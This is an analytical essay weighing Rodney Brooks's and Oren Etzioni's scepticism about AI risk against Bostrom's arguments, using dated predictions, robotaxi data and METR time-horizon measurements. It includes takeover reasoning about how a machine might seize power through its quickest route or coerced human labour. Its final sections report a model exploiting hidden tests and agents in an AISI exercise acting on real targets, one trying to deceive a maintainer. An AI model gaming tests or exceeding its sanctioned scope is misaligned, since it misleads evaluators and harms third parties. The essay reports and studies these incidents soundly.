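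Newton would be wrong about the gold, but he would be just as wrong to declare that no object of that size could let him talk to somebody on the other side of the world. Someone who doesn't know a machine's limits has no good reason either to panic or to relax.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that a prediction can be reasonable without specifying a mechanism, since a beginner at chess can be sure that a grandmaster will beat him without knowing which moves will do it. This is true, but the beginner's confidence rests on a long record of games, and there is no comparable record of superintelligences competing against civilisations. Chess also differs from the real world in that both players can see the whole board and neither has to wait for supplies to arrive.

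Brooks's charge of magic is weaker once there is a machine to examine. In his example, Newton would have learned by the next day that the phone's battery runs out. People can now find the limits of AI systems by giving them real tasks and seeing where they fail, but the systems they can test are well short of the ones Bostrom had in mind.

### Grumpy machines and old bombers

Brooks thinks that people who expect AI to escape control imagine the future as today's world with one new thing in it. He sees the same mistake in the film *Bicentennial Man*, where a man served breakfast by a walking, talking robot picks up a newspaper printed on paper. Brooks expects weaker machines to come long before any evil superintelligence: first merely annoying ones, then "really grumpy machines", then more belligerent ones. By the time a superintelligence could arrive, he thinks, people will have plenty of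 experience and will have changed both the machines and their surroundings. He allows that there may be challenges, but not sudden ones.

So far Brooks has been right that annoying machines would come before dangerous ones. Chatbots have already embarrassed a number of lawyers by inventing legal precedents, and nothing like a superintelligence exists yet. How much this order helps depends on how long each stage lasts. People can prepare if the change from annoying to dangerous takes thirty years, but in Bostrom's fast takeoff it takes days at most, which is too little time to learn much from the earlier machines.

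Brooks also argues that people replace physical things slowly. He grants that a company such as Facebook can release new software features almost hourly, because extra copies of a program cost next to nothing and the company can withdraw bad features. But each new piece of hardware costs money, so owners keep what they have. The US Air Force was still flying B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s and expected to fly them until at least 2040. Brooks had seen factory computers running Windows 3.0, released in 1990, because they still did their one job.

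Brooks's best example is the programmable logic controller, the small computer that runs most factory machinery. Manufacturers introduced it in 1968 to replace banks of electrical relays, and in 2017 technicians still programmed it as if it were a network of relays. To change how information moved through a factory, consultants spent weeks working out what was there, and then teams of tradespeople rewired it. One big maker of the equipment told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. Even Tesla, which he credits with the most AI-enhanced car, was advertising for people who knew the old controllers.

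This is strong evidence against the idea that a clever design turns into a working factory by itself. It is also a problem for Brooks's argument about grumpy machines, because people would have to adapt to the machines using the same slow factories and the same reluctant owners. Brooks gave an example of this slowness when he first published his dated predictions. The Internet's original addressing system had room for only about four billion devices. Engineers had defined a larger one by 1996, and no technical obstacle prevented the switch, but in 2014 about 99% of traffic still used the old one. If network owners took that long over an upgrade they knew they needed, they may not quickly strengthen their defences against a machine that many of them don't believe in.

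Old equipment does offer some protection. The controllers Brooks describes are wired point to point, and an intruder can't reach a machine that isn't on a network. But the owners didn't choose that wiring to keep out an AI, and they may connect the machines to a network for convenience.

### The Frisbee photograph

The 2017 essay also makes several claims about what machines could do that are now out of date. Brooks describes a program that labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in the park. We would assume that a person who said this also knew the shape of a Frisbee, roughly how far someone can throw one, whether people can eat one and whether a three-month-old baby can play. Brooks wrote that the labelling programs had "no chance of answering those questions".

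He was right about those programs, which could only produce labels. But he also concluded more broadly that AI systems were "incredibly narrow" and that each new field needed its own code, training data and design. Within a few years, a single large language model, a network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, could translate, write programs and discuss the law. The public has been able to show photographs to such systems since 2023, and they can answer questions about Frisbees and babies with little trouble. Davis conceded the progress on common sense in 2023.

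Brooks has conceded part of this too. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reprints a comment from three years earlier that ChatGPT and similar programs went "way past the old comparisons" for machine conversation. He still thinks people overrate them. The first time he used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for moving software to a new Apple chip. The library functions it named looked exactly like Apple's but didn't exist. A human programmer who gave such precise advice would almost certainly have known whether the functions were real.

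That is a much better example than the Frisbee. It supports his general warning that we shouldn't infer from a machine's good performance at one task that it has the other abilities a person who did as well would have, but not his claim that machines will stay narrow. He repeated that claim in January 2018, when he predicted "point solutions for a long, long time to come". He has since acknowledged real progress in programs that help people write code, though he calls that a narrow field.

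Another of the seven sins was "exponentialism". The storage in a $400 iPod went from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and if it had kept doubling every year it would have reached about 160,000 by 2017. The best iPhone of that year had 256. Brooks called the success of deep learning "an isolated event" and said there was no law about when the next one would come. He is right that no law requires steady progress, although the length of task that AI systems can complete, called their time horizon, has since grown fairly regularly. Storage also stopped growing because hardly anyone needed more room for music, and it isn't obvious that companies or governments will ever feel they have enough intelligence.

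### Dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks posted three tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel because he was tired of pundits who took no responsibility for being wrong. The predictions run to 2050, when he will be 95. In the tables, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means "not in my lifetime". He said his milestones for driverless cars referred to viable businesses, not demonstrations.

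Brooks based his forecasts on how much of a technology already existed. He considered electric cars easy because people had been making brakes, seats and windscreen wipers for a century. A hyperloop, which would fire passengers through a tube in sealed capsules, was hard because engineers would have to invent nearly every part. If nobody had yet shown a technology working in a laboratory, he predicted it was a long way off.

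The January 2026 scorecard covers most of the predictions in the table below. The July 2026 post *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* adds some final marks. The outcomes are as Brooks reports them.

| Prediction | Date | Outcome by mid-2026 | Brooks's own grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Nothing he accepted before 2022, when Cruise began a night service in San Francisco | Correct |
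| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere | NET 2032 | By the end of 2024 Waymo had a San Francisco service that "looks and feels like this", with human helpers | "Hemming and hawing" |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo in five cities in 2025, with ten promised for 2026 | Correct, called early |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Less than 8.5% in 2025 | Correct, called early |
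| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 | Correct |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't fall into obvious patterns | Demonstration NET 2023, in use 2025 | Fluent conversation, but in his view no adequate memory | Too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration NET 2026, product NET 2030 | No demonstration in a cluttered home with even a single step | Correct on the demonstration, product still open |
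| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one such task | Correct, called early |

Brooks's record on timing is good, especially compared with what others were predicting. In 2017 he collected twenty predictions about self-driving cars, nearly all by executives. By his count, none of the eighteen that had fallen due by the end of 2025 had come true. Brooks noted in 2022 that Uber had once expected to have 75,000 autonomous vehicles on the road in 2019 and driverless taxis in 13 cities by 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020.

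### Who helps the taxis

Brooks's prediction for 2032 has caused him the most trouble. Anyone in San Francisco can now take a driverless taxi from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company. In August 2025, Waymo had about 1,800 cars in five cities, 800 of them in San Francisco, according to a website that added up the company's public disclosures. A year later, according to Brooks, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco alone.

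Brooks doesn't count this as driverless, because people help the cars. He lists three groups: remote customer agents who talk to passengers, a second remote team that gives instructions to stuck cars, and gig workers who shut doors passengers have left open and do other small jobs on the street. He describes standing in front of a Waymo on his own steep road while it repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery truck with a long load sticking out the back. It eventually turned around, and he infers that someone at the company had told it to.

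Better evidence comes from a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo later said that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for a "confirmation check" first. That day the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals. Requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stopped cars blocked junctions that were already jammed.

Brooks was already using this test before he started losing. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* includes a January 2019 comment in which he said that driverless means no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". But he hasn't applied the test consistently. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* he described his three rides with Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, as "truly driverless". He withdrew that after Cruise admitted that staff stepped in a few percent of the time. And Waymo's staff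 don't drive the cars, as he acknowledges. They tell a car what to do next.

A neutral judge could reasonably call the 2032 prediction wrong. Brooks explained in 2018 that he meant the sort of service that Uber and ordinary taxis provided, and most passengers would probably say they have it. His best defence is that he was predicting profitable businesses, though he emphasises this less. Waymo had annual revenue of about $350 million, but whether it makes a profit will depend largely on how much human help it needs. Brooks also complains, with some justification, that the taxi often won't take him to his own front door.

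The prediction about fifty cities looks much safer. To prove it wrong, Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty during 2027, and in May 2026 it stopped driving on freeways after safety incidents. The figures for 2026 are Brooks's own, but they would have to be far off for the forecast to fail.

Brooks gives the gig workers too little attention. A Waymo can't close its own door, so the company pays a stranger about $20, through an app called Honk, to do it. This is a small, harmless version of Bostrom's suggestion that a machine without hands could hire people for physical work. But the cars also depend on control-room staff who want them to succeed. Though a machine at odds with its makers could probably still find someone to shut a door, it would have trouble getting advice from those staff.

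### Robots with hands

Brooks's forecasts about robots have been more accurate than his forecasts about taxis. In January 2026 he could not find a robot that had shown it could get around a cluttered home with a step in it, or carry a parcel from a van to just inside somebody's front door. He says a nine-year-old can deliver lighter packages, even if that means climbing unfamiliar stairs to a dark porch and working out how to use an unfamiliar parcel bin.

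Brooks is scathing about two-legged humanoid robots, on which investors have spent billions. He doesn't count the dances their makers film as work, since these are rehearsed routines on a hard, empty floor. He says that the robots usually grasp objects, if at all, with a slow pinch, and that somebody operates them by remote control when they appear in person. Their batteries last minutes, and they can't get up after a fall. He also thinks their makers are training them on the wrong data, because the methods mostly ignore forces and inertia, and he says this turns robots into "just apps with legs and arms".

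Brooks has a financial interest in the matter, because his current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors, if not always for the same jobs. But he built his first humanoid at MIT in the 1990s, and one of his later companies delivered thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies to factories. Others in the industry have said much the same as he does. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of December 2025 in which one founder after another played down the excitement at an industry event. An executive at Agility Robotics said that his company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". These statements are probably true, since they come from people who are raising money for the products they say aren't ready.

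One difficulty involves the off switch that Davis thought "very easily done". Factory robots have a big red button that cuts power to the motors, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall on someone nearby if its power is cut. In an earlier design, Brooks's engineers used the motors as brakes so that the arms wouldn't drop on anyone when the power went off, and he thinks someone may find a similar trick for walking machines. This is an engineering problem, but it shows that switching off a machine safely can take some invention even when the machine isn't resisting.

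In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, from 2025, Brooks says the dexterity of robots in actual use will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. That is a bold forecast given how badly his 2017 claims about language and images turned out, since in both cases he was betting against learning from large amounts of data. But hands may be a harder case, because people had already put a vast amount of text and pictures on the Internet when researchers wanted it for training, while nobody had been recording what their fingertips felt.

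### Brooks as his own examiner

By January 2023 Brooks had marked 14 of his own predictions correct, one too pessimistic, and one or two too optimistic. But most of his dates are "no earlier than" (NET) dates, which are wrong only if the event happens sooner. "NET 2028" is right if the event comes in 2028, in 2090 or never. Someone who wrote "NET 2100" beside every item in the tables would have scored nearly as well while telling us almost nothing.

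Brooks was arguing with people who had promised things by particular dates, and "no earlier than" is the natural way to contradict them. He also marked some predictions "BY", and those fail if the event comes late. He predicted that two companies would have launched people into orbit on American rockets by 2022, but the second didn't do so until 2024. He also predicted that private sub-orbital flights would take off more than once a week by 2026, but early that year the only company still flying them announced a two-year pause. He expects to miss his 2031 deadline for a city to ban human drivers from a large area. In all of these he expected progress too soon, which supports his main contention better than his correct predictions do.

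Brooks also grades his own predictions. In January 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for results that look like what he said would take much longer but aren't what people had promised. This is reasonable, since companies do quietly redefine their goals. "Flying cars", for example, used to mean cars but now means electric helicopters without wheels. But the category also lets Brooks say that an event hasn't really happened, which he wouldn't allow his opponents to do. He objected to arguments about superintelligence because no result could refute them, so he should be wary of a grade that makes his own predictions harder to refute.

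The mark for the "next big thing" is also generous. Brooks predicted something beyond deep learning, but large language models are deep learning on an enormous scale. He explains that they use the same kind of networks with many more layers. He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models, and that he was lucky with the date.

Brooks says he has never altered the original text of his tables, yet the first taxi prediction reads "NET 2022" in the 2018 post and the 2020 scorecard, and "NET 2021" in the 2023 and 2026 scorecards. This is probably a copying error that an outside examiner might have caught, and it doesn't change the grade.

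Brooks doesn't always score himself favourably. For the fifty-city prediction, he relaxed his definition to count taxis with remote helpers, which made it easier for Waymo to prove him wrong. He also gave himself a bad mark for the conversational agent, though someone else might have been kinder. But his scorecard omits some of his forecasts. Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, quotes his warning that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". Two years later, Brooks said popular excitement about AI was at its peak. He had only said that a winter might come, so this isn't exactly a failed prediction.

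### Four time scales

Brooks set out the theory behind the dates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026). He says people go wrong because they mix up four processes that run at different speeds.

A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. The first mathematical models of neurons appeared in 1943, and something like today's version existed by 1960, but it didn't beat other methods of recognising images until 2012. Once an idea works, researchers often rush to build on it, making a major improvement every six months or so.

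Hype moves faster than deployment. In mid-2025, Brooks noticed no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, but a year later nearly every AI advertisement he saw was about them. He also remembers a clothing company boasting on television about the nanotechnology in its chinos.

Deployment at scale comes next and typically takes twenty years or more, even for software. Bell Labs began work on the Unix operating system in 1969. Linux, a free version, dates from 1991, and Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes longer. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 such cars were still a tiny fraction of San Francisco's traffic. In *Deployment at scale takes decades* he gives a similar example, software that lets a robot map a place while working out where it is. He helped invent the method in 1985, and it took about thirty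 years to start becoming practical.

Reshaping the world's economy takes longest. Brooks estimates that electricity in the home, commercial air travel and the shipping container each needed more than fifty years of continuous use at scale to do so.

A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter, and suggested that AI might need ten years where the car needed fifty. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake and wanted to feel special. That didn't answer a good empirical question, and the examples Brooks chose are all slow ones.

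In 2018 Brooks had given a much better answer to nearly the same question. Mobile phones spread quickly, he said, because people could use them alongside what they already had. Driverless cars need street space, so a city has to take something away from somebody to make room. By that standard chatbots are more like phones, since they run on computers and networks already in place. Companies have still been slow to get much out of them because their own habits have to change, but a machine that wanted power wouldn't necessarily have to wait for companies to change.

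Brooks himself gives an example of physical technology that grew fast. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, and he admits that he didn't see it coming. About half of those launches carried SpaceX's own cargo, mostly satellites for its Internet service, so the company didn't have to persuade anybody to change their ways. He also mentions the V-2 rocket of the Second World War. Germany built the rockets with slave labour and fired more than 3,000 of them in eight months. Deployment seems to be slowest when many independent people have to agree to it, and much quicker when one owner is its own customer or can force others to work.

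This limits what his history can tell us about a machine that chooses its own route to power. Suppose that it has $n$ possible routes, which would take times $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$. Brooks's examples are evidence about a typical $T$. The machine, if it can tell which route is quickest, only cares about

$\min(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n)$

If nine routes take thirty years each and the tenth takes a month, the average is 27 years, but the machine needs only the quickest one. A list of technologies that spread slowly can't rule out such a route, though nobody has shown that one exists, or that it would lead to control of the world and not just to a great deal of damage.

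Slow deployment isn't necessarily safe. The American military nearly cancelled the GPS satellites several times in the 1980s, but airliners, farms and the electricity grid now depend on them. In his 2017 essay Brooks says that if GPS went away we would be "cold, hungry, and quite possibly dead". An AI system that spread just as gradually could become equally hard to switch off, even if it never hid itself or attacked anyone.

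Brooks's evidence is most useful on what a machine could do after it had seized power. If rewiring one factory takes weeks of work by consultants and tradespeople, a machine that had killed all the tradespeople would soon be unable to keep many of its factories running. Until robots have much better hands, it would need human labor, which it could get by threatening people, paying them or misleading them. That gives people some bargaining power for as long as his forecast about dexterity holds. Bostrom's answer is that the machine could build equipment at molecular scale, which would need neither hands nor electricians. Brooks can fairly call that part magic, because nobody has built anything like it or knows what its limits would be.

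## Oren Etzioni: intelligence is not autonomy, and warning signs would come first

Etzioni doubts that a machine would ever try to take over, whereas Davis and Brooks mostly asked whether one that tried could succeed. He has also argued that superintelligence is too far off to worry about and that people would get clear warning before it came.

### The calculator

Etzioni's December 2014 essay, which a blog reposted as *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), answered Elon Musk, who had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Stephen Hawking, who had warned that it could end the human race. Etzioni thought the popular fear was wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a smart computer will have a will of its own and set its own goals. He compared this to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations, since both are tools that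 need human input and direction. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had no desire to play *Wheel of Fortune*. Computer viruses act on their own, and he found some of them scary, but they aren't intelligent.

He also thought the best programs weren't very intelligent yet. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from his department at the University of Washington, quotes him as writing that the programs couldn't read elementary school textbooks or pass fourth-grade science tests. His own institute was trying to build a program that could. His claim lasted about five years, until the institute announced in 2019 that its system Aristo had answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade science exam.

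Etzioni's boldest claim in the essay was that "full artificial intelligence" within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid striking the Earth and annihilating us. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in any 25 years is about one in four million. He was presumably exaggerating for effect, because nobody in 2014 had grounds for that much confidence.

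### Two meanings of autonomy

"Autonomy" can mean that a system works for a long time without supervision or that it has goals of its own. A night watchman has both kinds, since he does his rounds unsupervised and also wants things for himself, such as sleep or more money. The two nearly always go together in people, but they don't have to in machines.

Etzioni developed his distinction between intelligence and autonomy in the lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017). He called the two "orthogonal", meaning that either can be high while the other is low. He gave teenagers drinking on a Saturday night as an example of high autonomy and low intelligence. AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the year before, was the reverse, since it couldn't decide to play a different game. His examples of dangerous autonomy were viruses and a weapon that could launch itself,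 fly halfway round the world and kill somebody without a human decision.

These examples mix the two meanings. AlphaGo has no goals of its own, but neither does a virus or the weapon, and those are dangerous because they act without supervision. By Etzioni's own account, then, a machine can do great harm without having goals of its own, and the worrying combination would be high intelligence with little supervision. In 2017 he could fairly say that hardly any such machines existed.

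In another example, Etzioni imagined telling the assistant on his laptop to reduce his hard drive usage, only for it to delete a dataset that took him years to assemble, then a funding proposal and all its copies. He used the example to show that a machine needs common sense before it can follow a rule against doing harm. That is true, but the example also shows that a machine without a will of its own could destroy years of someone's work by doing exactly what it was told.

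That is quite close to what worries Bostrom. He argues that money, computing power and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any ambitious goal, including one that a person assigned, so a machine wouldn't have to rebel to be dangerous. His "orthogonality thesis" says that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal, and he agrees with Etzioni that cleverness doesn't produce a will to dominate. The calculator example is a good answer to the films Etzioni complained about, but it doesn't address most of the argument in Bostrom's book.

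Etzioni's argument also has a commercial version. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a May 2015 blog post that sets his view beside similar ones from Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Michael Littman, asks who would want a self-driving car that might demand a raise or refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods. Probably nobody would, but customers will pay for a machine that needs less supervision, and AI companies have spent the years since then trying to build one.

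### What eighty fellows said

Etzioni next surveyed his colleagues. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that in March 2016 the AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior members elected for sustained contributions. Its only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

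| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying the experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him.

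In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same magazine, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the survey hadn't asked anybody about a threat to humanity. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and then read that he wasn't worried. Bostrom's book cites a survey that did ask about danger, and more than half of the highly cited AI researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Dafoe and Russell also noted that Etzioni's figures would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

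Their main point was that superintelligence could be dangerous even if it was far off. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, we should ignore climate change too. They added that confident experts can be wrong about the date. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that Etzioni was making one, and plenty of technologies that experts dismissed never came to anything. The climate comparison is better because it applies even if Etzioni was right about the date.

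Etzioni's reply, printed below theirs, was gracious but rather evasive. He apologised for quoting an anonymous comment that compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that all three of them wanted claims about risk to rest on data, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom. On their remaining differences, he said that "time will tell". He didn't explain why a danger thirty years off should count as no danger, and he more or less conceded the point elsewhere, telling Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, though neither urgent nor imminent.

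The fellows' first ten years ended in March 2026 without a machine that researchers agree is superintelligent, so the zero in the top row was correct. The next row runs until 2041. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks superintelligence could come within one to ten years, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. If that is right, the most accurate forecasters among the eighty fellows were the six (7.5%) whom Etzioni's headline passed over. Their answers are also hard to reconcile with his asteroid comparison, since they expected superintelligence within roughly the period in which he had thought even "full artificial intelligence" almost impossible.

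### Four canaries

By 2020 Etzioni had tired of trading guesses about dates. He told the philosopher John Etchemendy, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), that he wanted to approach the question more empirically. Earlier that year he had published an essay naming four "canaries", or early warning signs, which were abilities that AI would have to acquire before it came near human level. As long as none of them appeared, he thought, superintelligence was decades or even centuries away. An online reply, *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”*, reprints the essay and disputes it almost line by line.

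The warning sign that most interested Etzioni was an AI system formulating its own learning problems. A person learning to drive, for example, decides to practise parallel parking, notices that the angle was wrong and remembers the instructor's advice about the mirrors. In machine learning, people choose the problem, label the examples and decide what counts as success, and the machine does only the "last mile". He compared this to baby penguins eating fish that a parent has caught and chewed, which doesn't count as fishing. The *Response* pointed out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had needed little of this preparation, because its makers simply trained it on a huge amount of text from the Internet.

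This sign has partly appeared. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 post from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reach the conclusion in the title and add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". OpenAI said in September that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, but that people still set its research priorities. Etzioni describes deciding what to learn as the important part, and people still seem to do most of that.

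Self-driving cars would be another warning sign only once they drove as well as people, including in unusual situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. Whether Waymo's taxis have reached that point is debatable because staff still advise the cars when they get stuck. Brooks's grade for his own forecast is debatable for the same reason.

Machines already read scans very well in 2020, but Etzioni wanted the AI doctor also to interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors and cope with the unexpected. Interviewing patients has turned out to be easier than he suggested. Google researchers reported in 2025 that their system AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than primary care doctors in typed consultations with actors playing patients, and that specialist physicians rated it higher on most measures of quality. But the doctors were at a disadvantage because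 they weren't used to consulting by text, and the actors worked from scripts, whereas a frightened patient may leave out an important symptom. An AI may have most of the knowledge Etzioni asked for, but none does a doctor's whole job, much of which involves physically examining and treating patients.

His last canary was a limited form of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Etzioni wrote that a substantive dialogue on a rich topic would count as the sign. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy wouldn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." The puzzle is based on the Winograd schemas that Davis used.

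Language models already did well on such puzzles by 2019, so Etzioni's example was out of date when he published it. One comment under the *Response* tried to correct him by citing a rise from 63% to 71%, but those figures were probably out of date too. The dialogue itself became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In the Stanford HAI interview, Etzioni had proposed a harder version that would begin with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored about 1,400 out of 1,600.

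### Would there be time?

The essay's reassurance depends on our having enough time to act after a sign appears. Etzioni wrote that we would then have "ample time" to design robust off switches and to identify red lines that AI must not cross. He gave no argument for this, and it conflicts with the purpose of his list of signs, which was to tell us when superintelligence was "around the corner". The *Response* pointed out that if a sign is good evidence that human-level AI is close, it can't also be evidence that we have a long time left.

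Suppose that $W$ is the time between a sign and the arrival of a dangerous machine, $d$ is the delay before people agree that the sign has appeared and start to act, and $P$ is the time the precautions take. Waiting for the sign is safe only if

$W > d + P$

Etzioni writes about the sign and assumes that $W$ is large. In the last few years we have learned more about $d$. The abilities he proposed as canaries arrived gradually, so there was no single day on which a sensible government would have said that the warning had come. Machines passed the pronoun test in a laboratory three years before most people had used a good chatbot, and informed people still disagree about whether San Francisco has driverless cars.

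$P$ doesn't look short either. The off switch has already proved harder to design than Davis expected, and red lines take even longer, because companies and governments with competing interests have to agree on them.

Nobody knows $W$, but some people in the industry think it has nearly run out. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that we would look back on "about this time" as when artificial general intelligence was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside evaluators disagree. Astra scored 99.9% on one prominent reasoning test, for instance, but 62.7% with neutral software around the model. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly.

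Both men sell AI, so their word is weak evidence of a date. But if Brockman was right, the time from ChatGPT to general intelligence was less than four years, and people spent much of that time arguing about whether the chatbots understood anything. Etzioni needed a reason to rule out such a short and disputed transition in advance.

Etzioni also argued against preparing early by accusing Bostrom of reasoning like Blaise Pascal, who argued that we should live as though God exists because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. Etzioni wrote that such arguments can justify anything, since one can equally imagine a God who punishes Christians. This is a fair objection to worrying about an event with almost no chance of happening, but three-quarters of the fellows in his own survey expected superintelligence eventually, so their answers don't support treating it as that kind of event. The *Response*,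 written as the new coronavirus was spreading, compared not preparing early to a government refusing to fund its disease control agency until a local epidemic has broken out.

Etzioni was right about the important question that opens his essay, whether we could wake up one morning dumbstruck to find that a super-powerful AI had emerged. So far, that hasn't happened. Progress has been public, and the warning signs he proposed were sensible ones to watch, but he was mistaken in thinking they meant we could wait.

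### Two days of work

The comparison with a calculator implies that a machine needs a person to direct it at every step. The time horizon now provides a rough way to measure whether that is true. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, and the machine may take much more or less time.

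The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of around 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

METR's later table puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached about three and a half hours, though METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. In spring 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", or two working days. The increase from three and a half minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months.

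METR says measured time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks don't extend far enough to measure them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model also exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same software. It found ways to see hidden tests and, in one task, hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts to cheat. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post.

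Even a sound measurement may overstate what AI systems can do. The writer Ramez Naam argues that a computer can only grade tasks with a clear right answer, and real jobs are messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to claim that AI systems manage much shorter real research tasks than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. He has hardly any figures from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable ones. A 50% success rate is also less impressive than it sounds, since few employers would let someone work unsupervised if they failed at half their two-day jobs.

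But even if Naam is right and the true figure is a tenth of METR's, a person can give a model one instruction and get back more than an hour and a half of skilled work, which no calculator has ever provided. Etzioni's comparison has therefore failed on the first meaning of autonomy, working without supervision. The time horizon has no bearing on the second meaning, because working for two days on an assigned task is not a sign that a model wants anything for itself.

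### Actions that nobody had ordered

A test that went wrong provides better evidence about goals. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, running it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of those runs an agent went outside the exercise and took unsanctioned action on the live Internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions.

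In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance stopped them.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine runs out of 43, or about one in five. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody should expect that rate in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed Internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and the public can't get the models in that form. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left behind accounts and materials that later ones used. The agents didn't break out of the secure environment that separated them from AISI's own systems.

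AISI thinks the agents had no ends of their own. It says that the agent acted "to complete the task it had been set", and the details fit. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving the permitted area. Even the messages that one agent left for others offered help with the same challenge. An agent with ends of its own would presumably do things that the task didn't call for, or carry on after finishing it, and the report describes nothing like that. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this overreach in pursuit of an assigned task "genie behavior".

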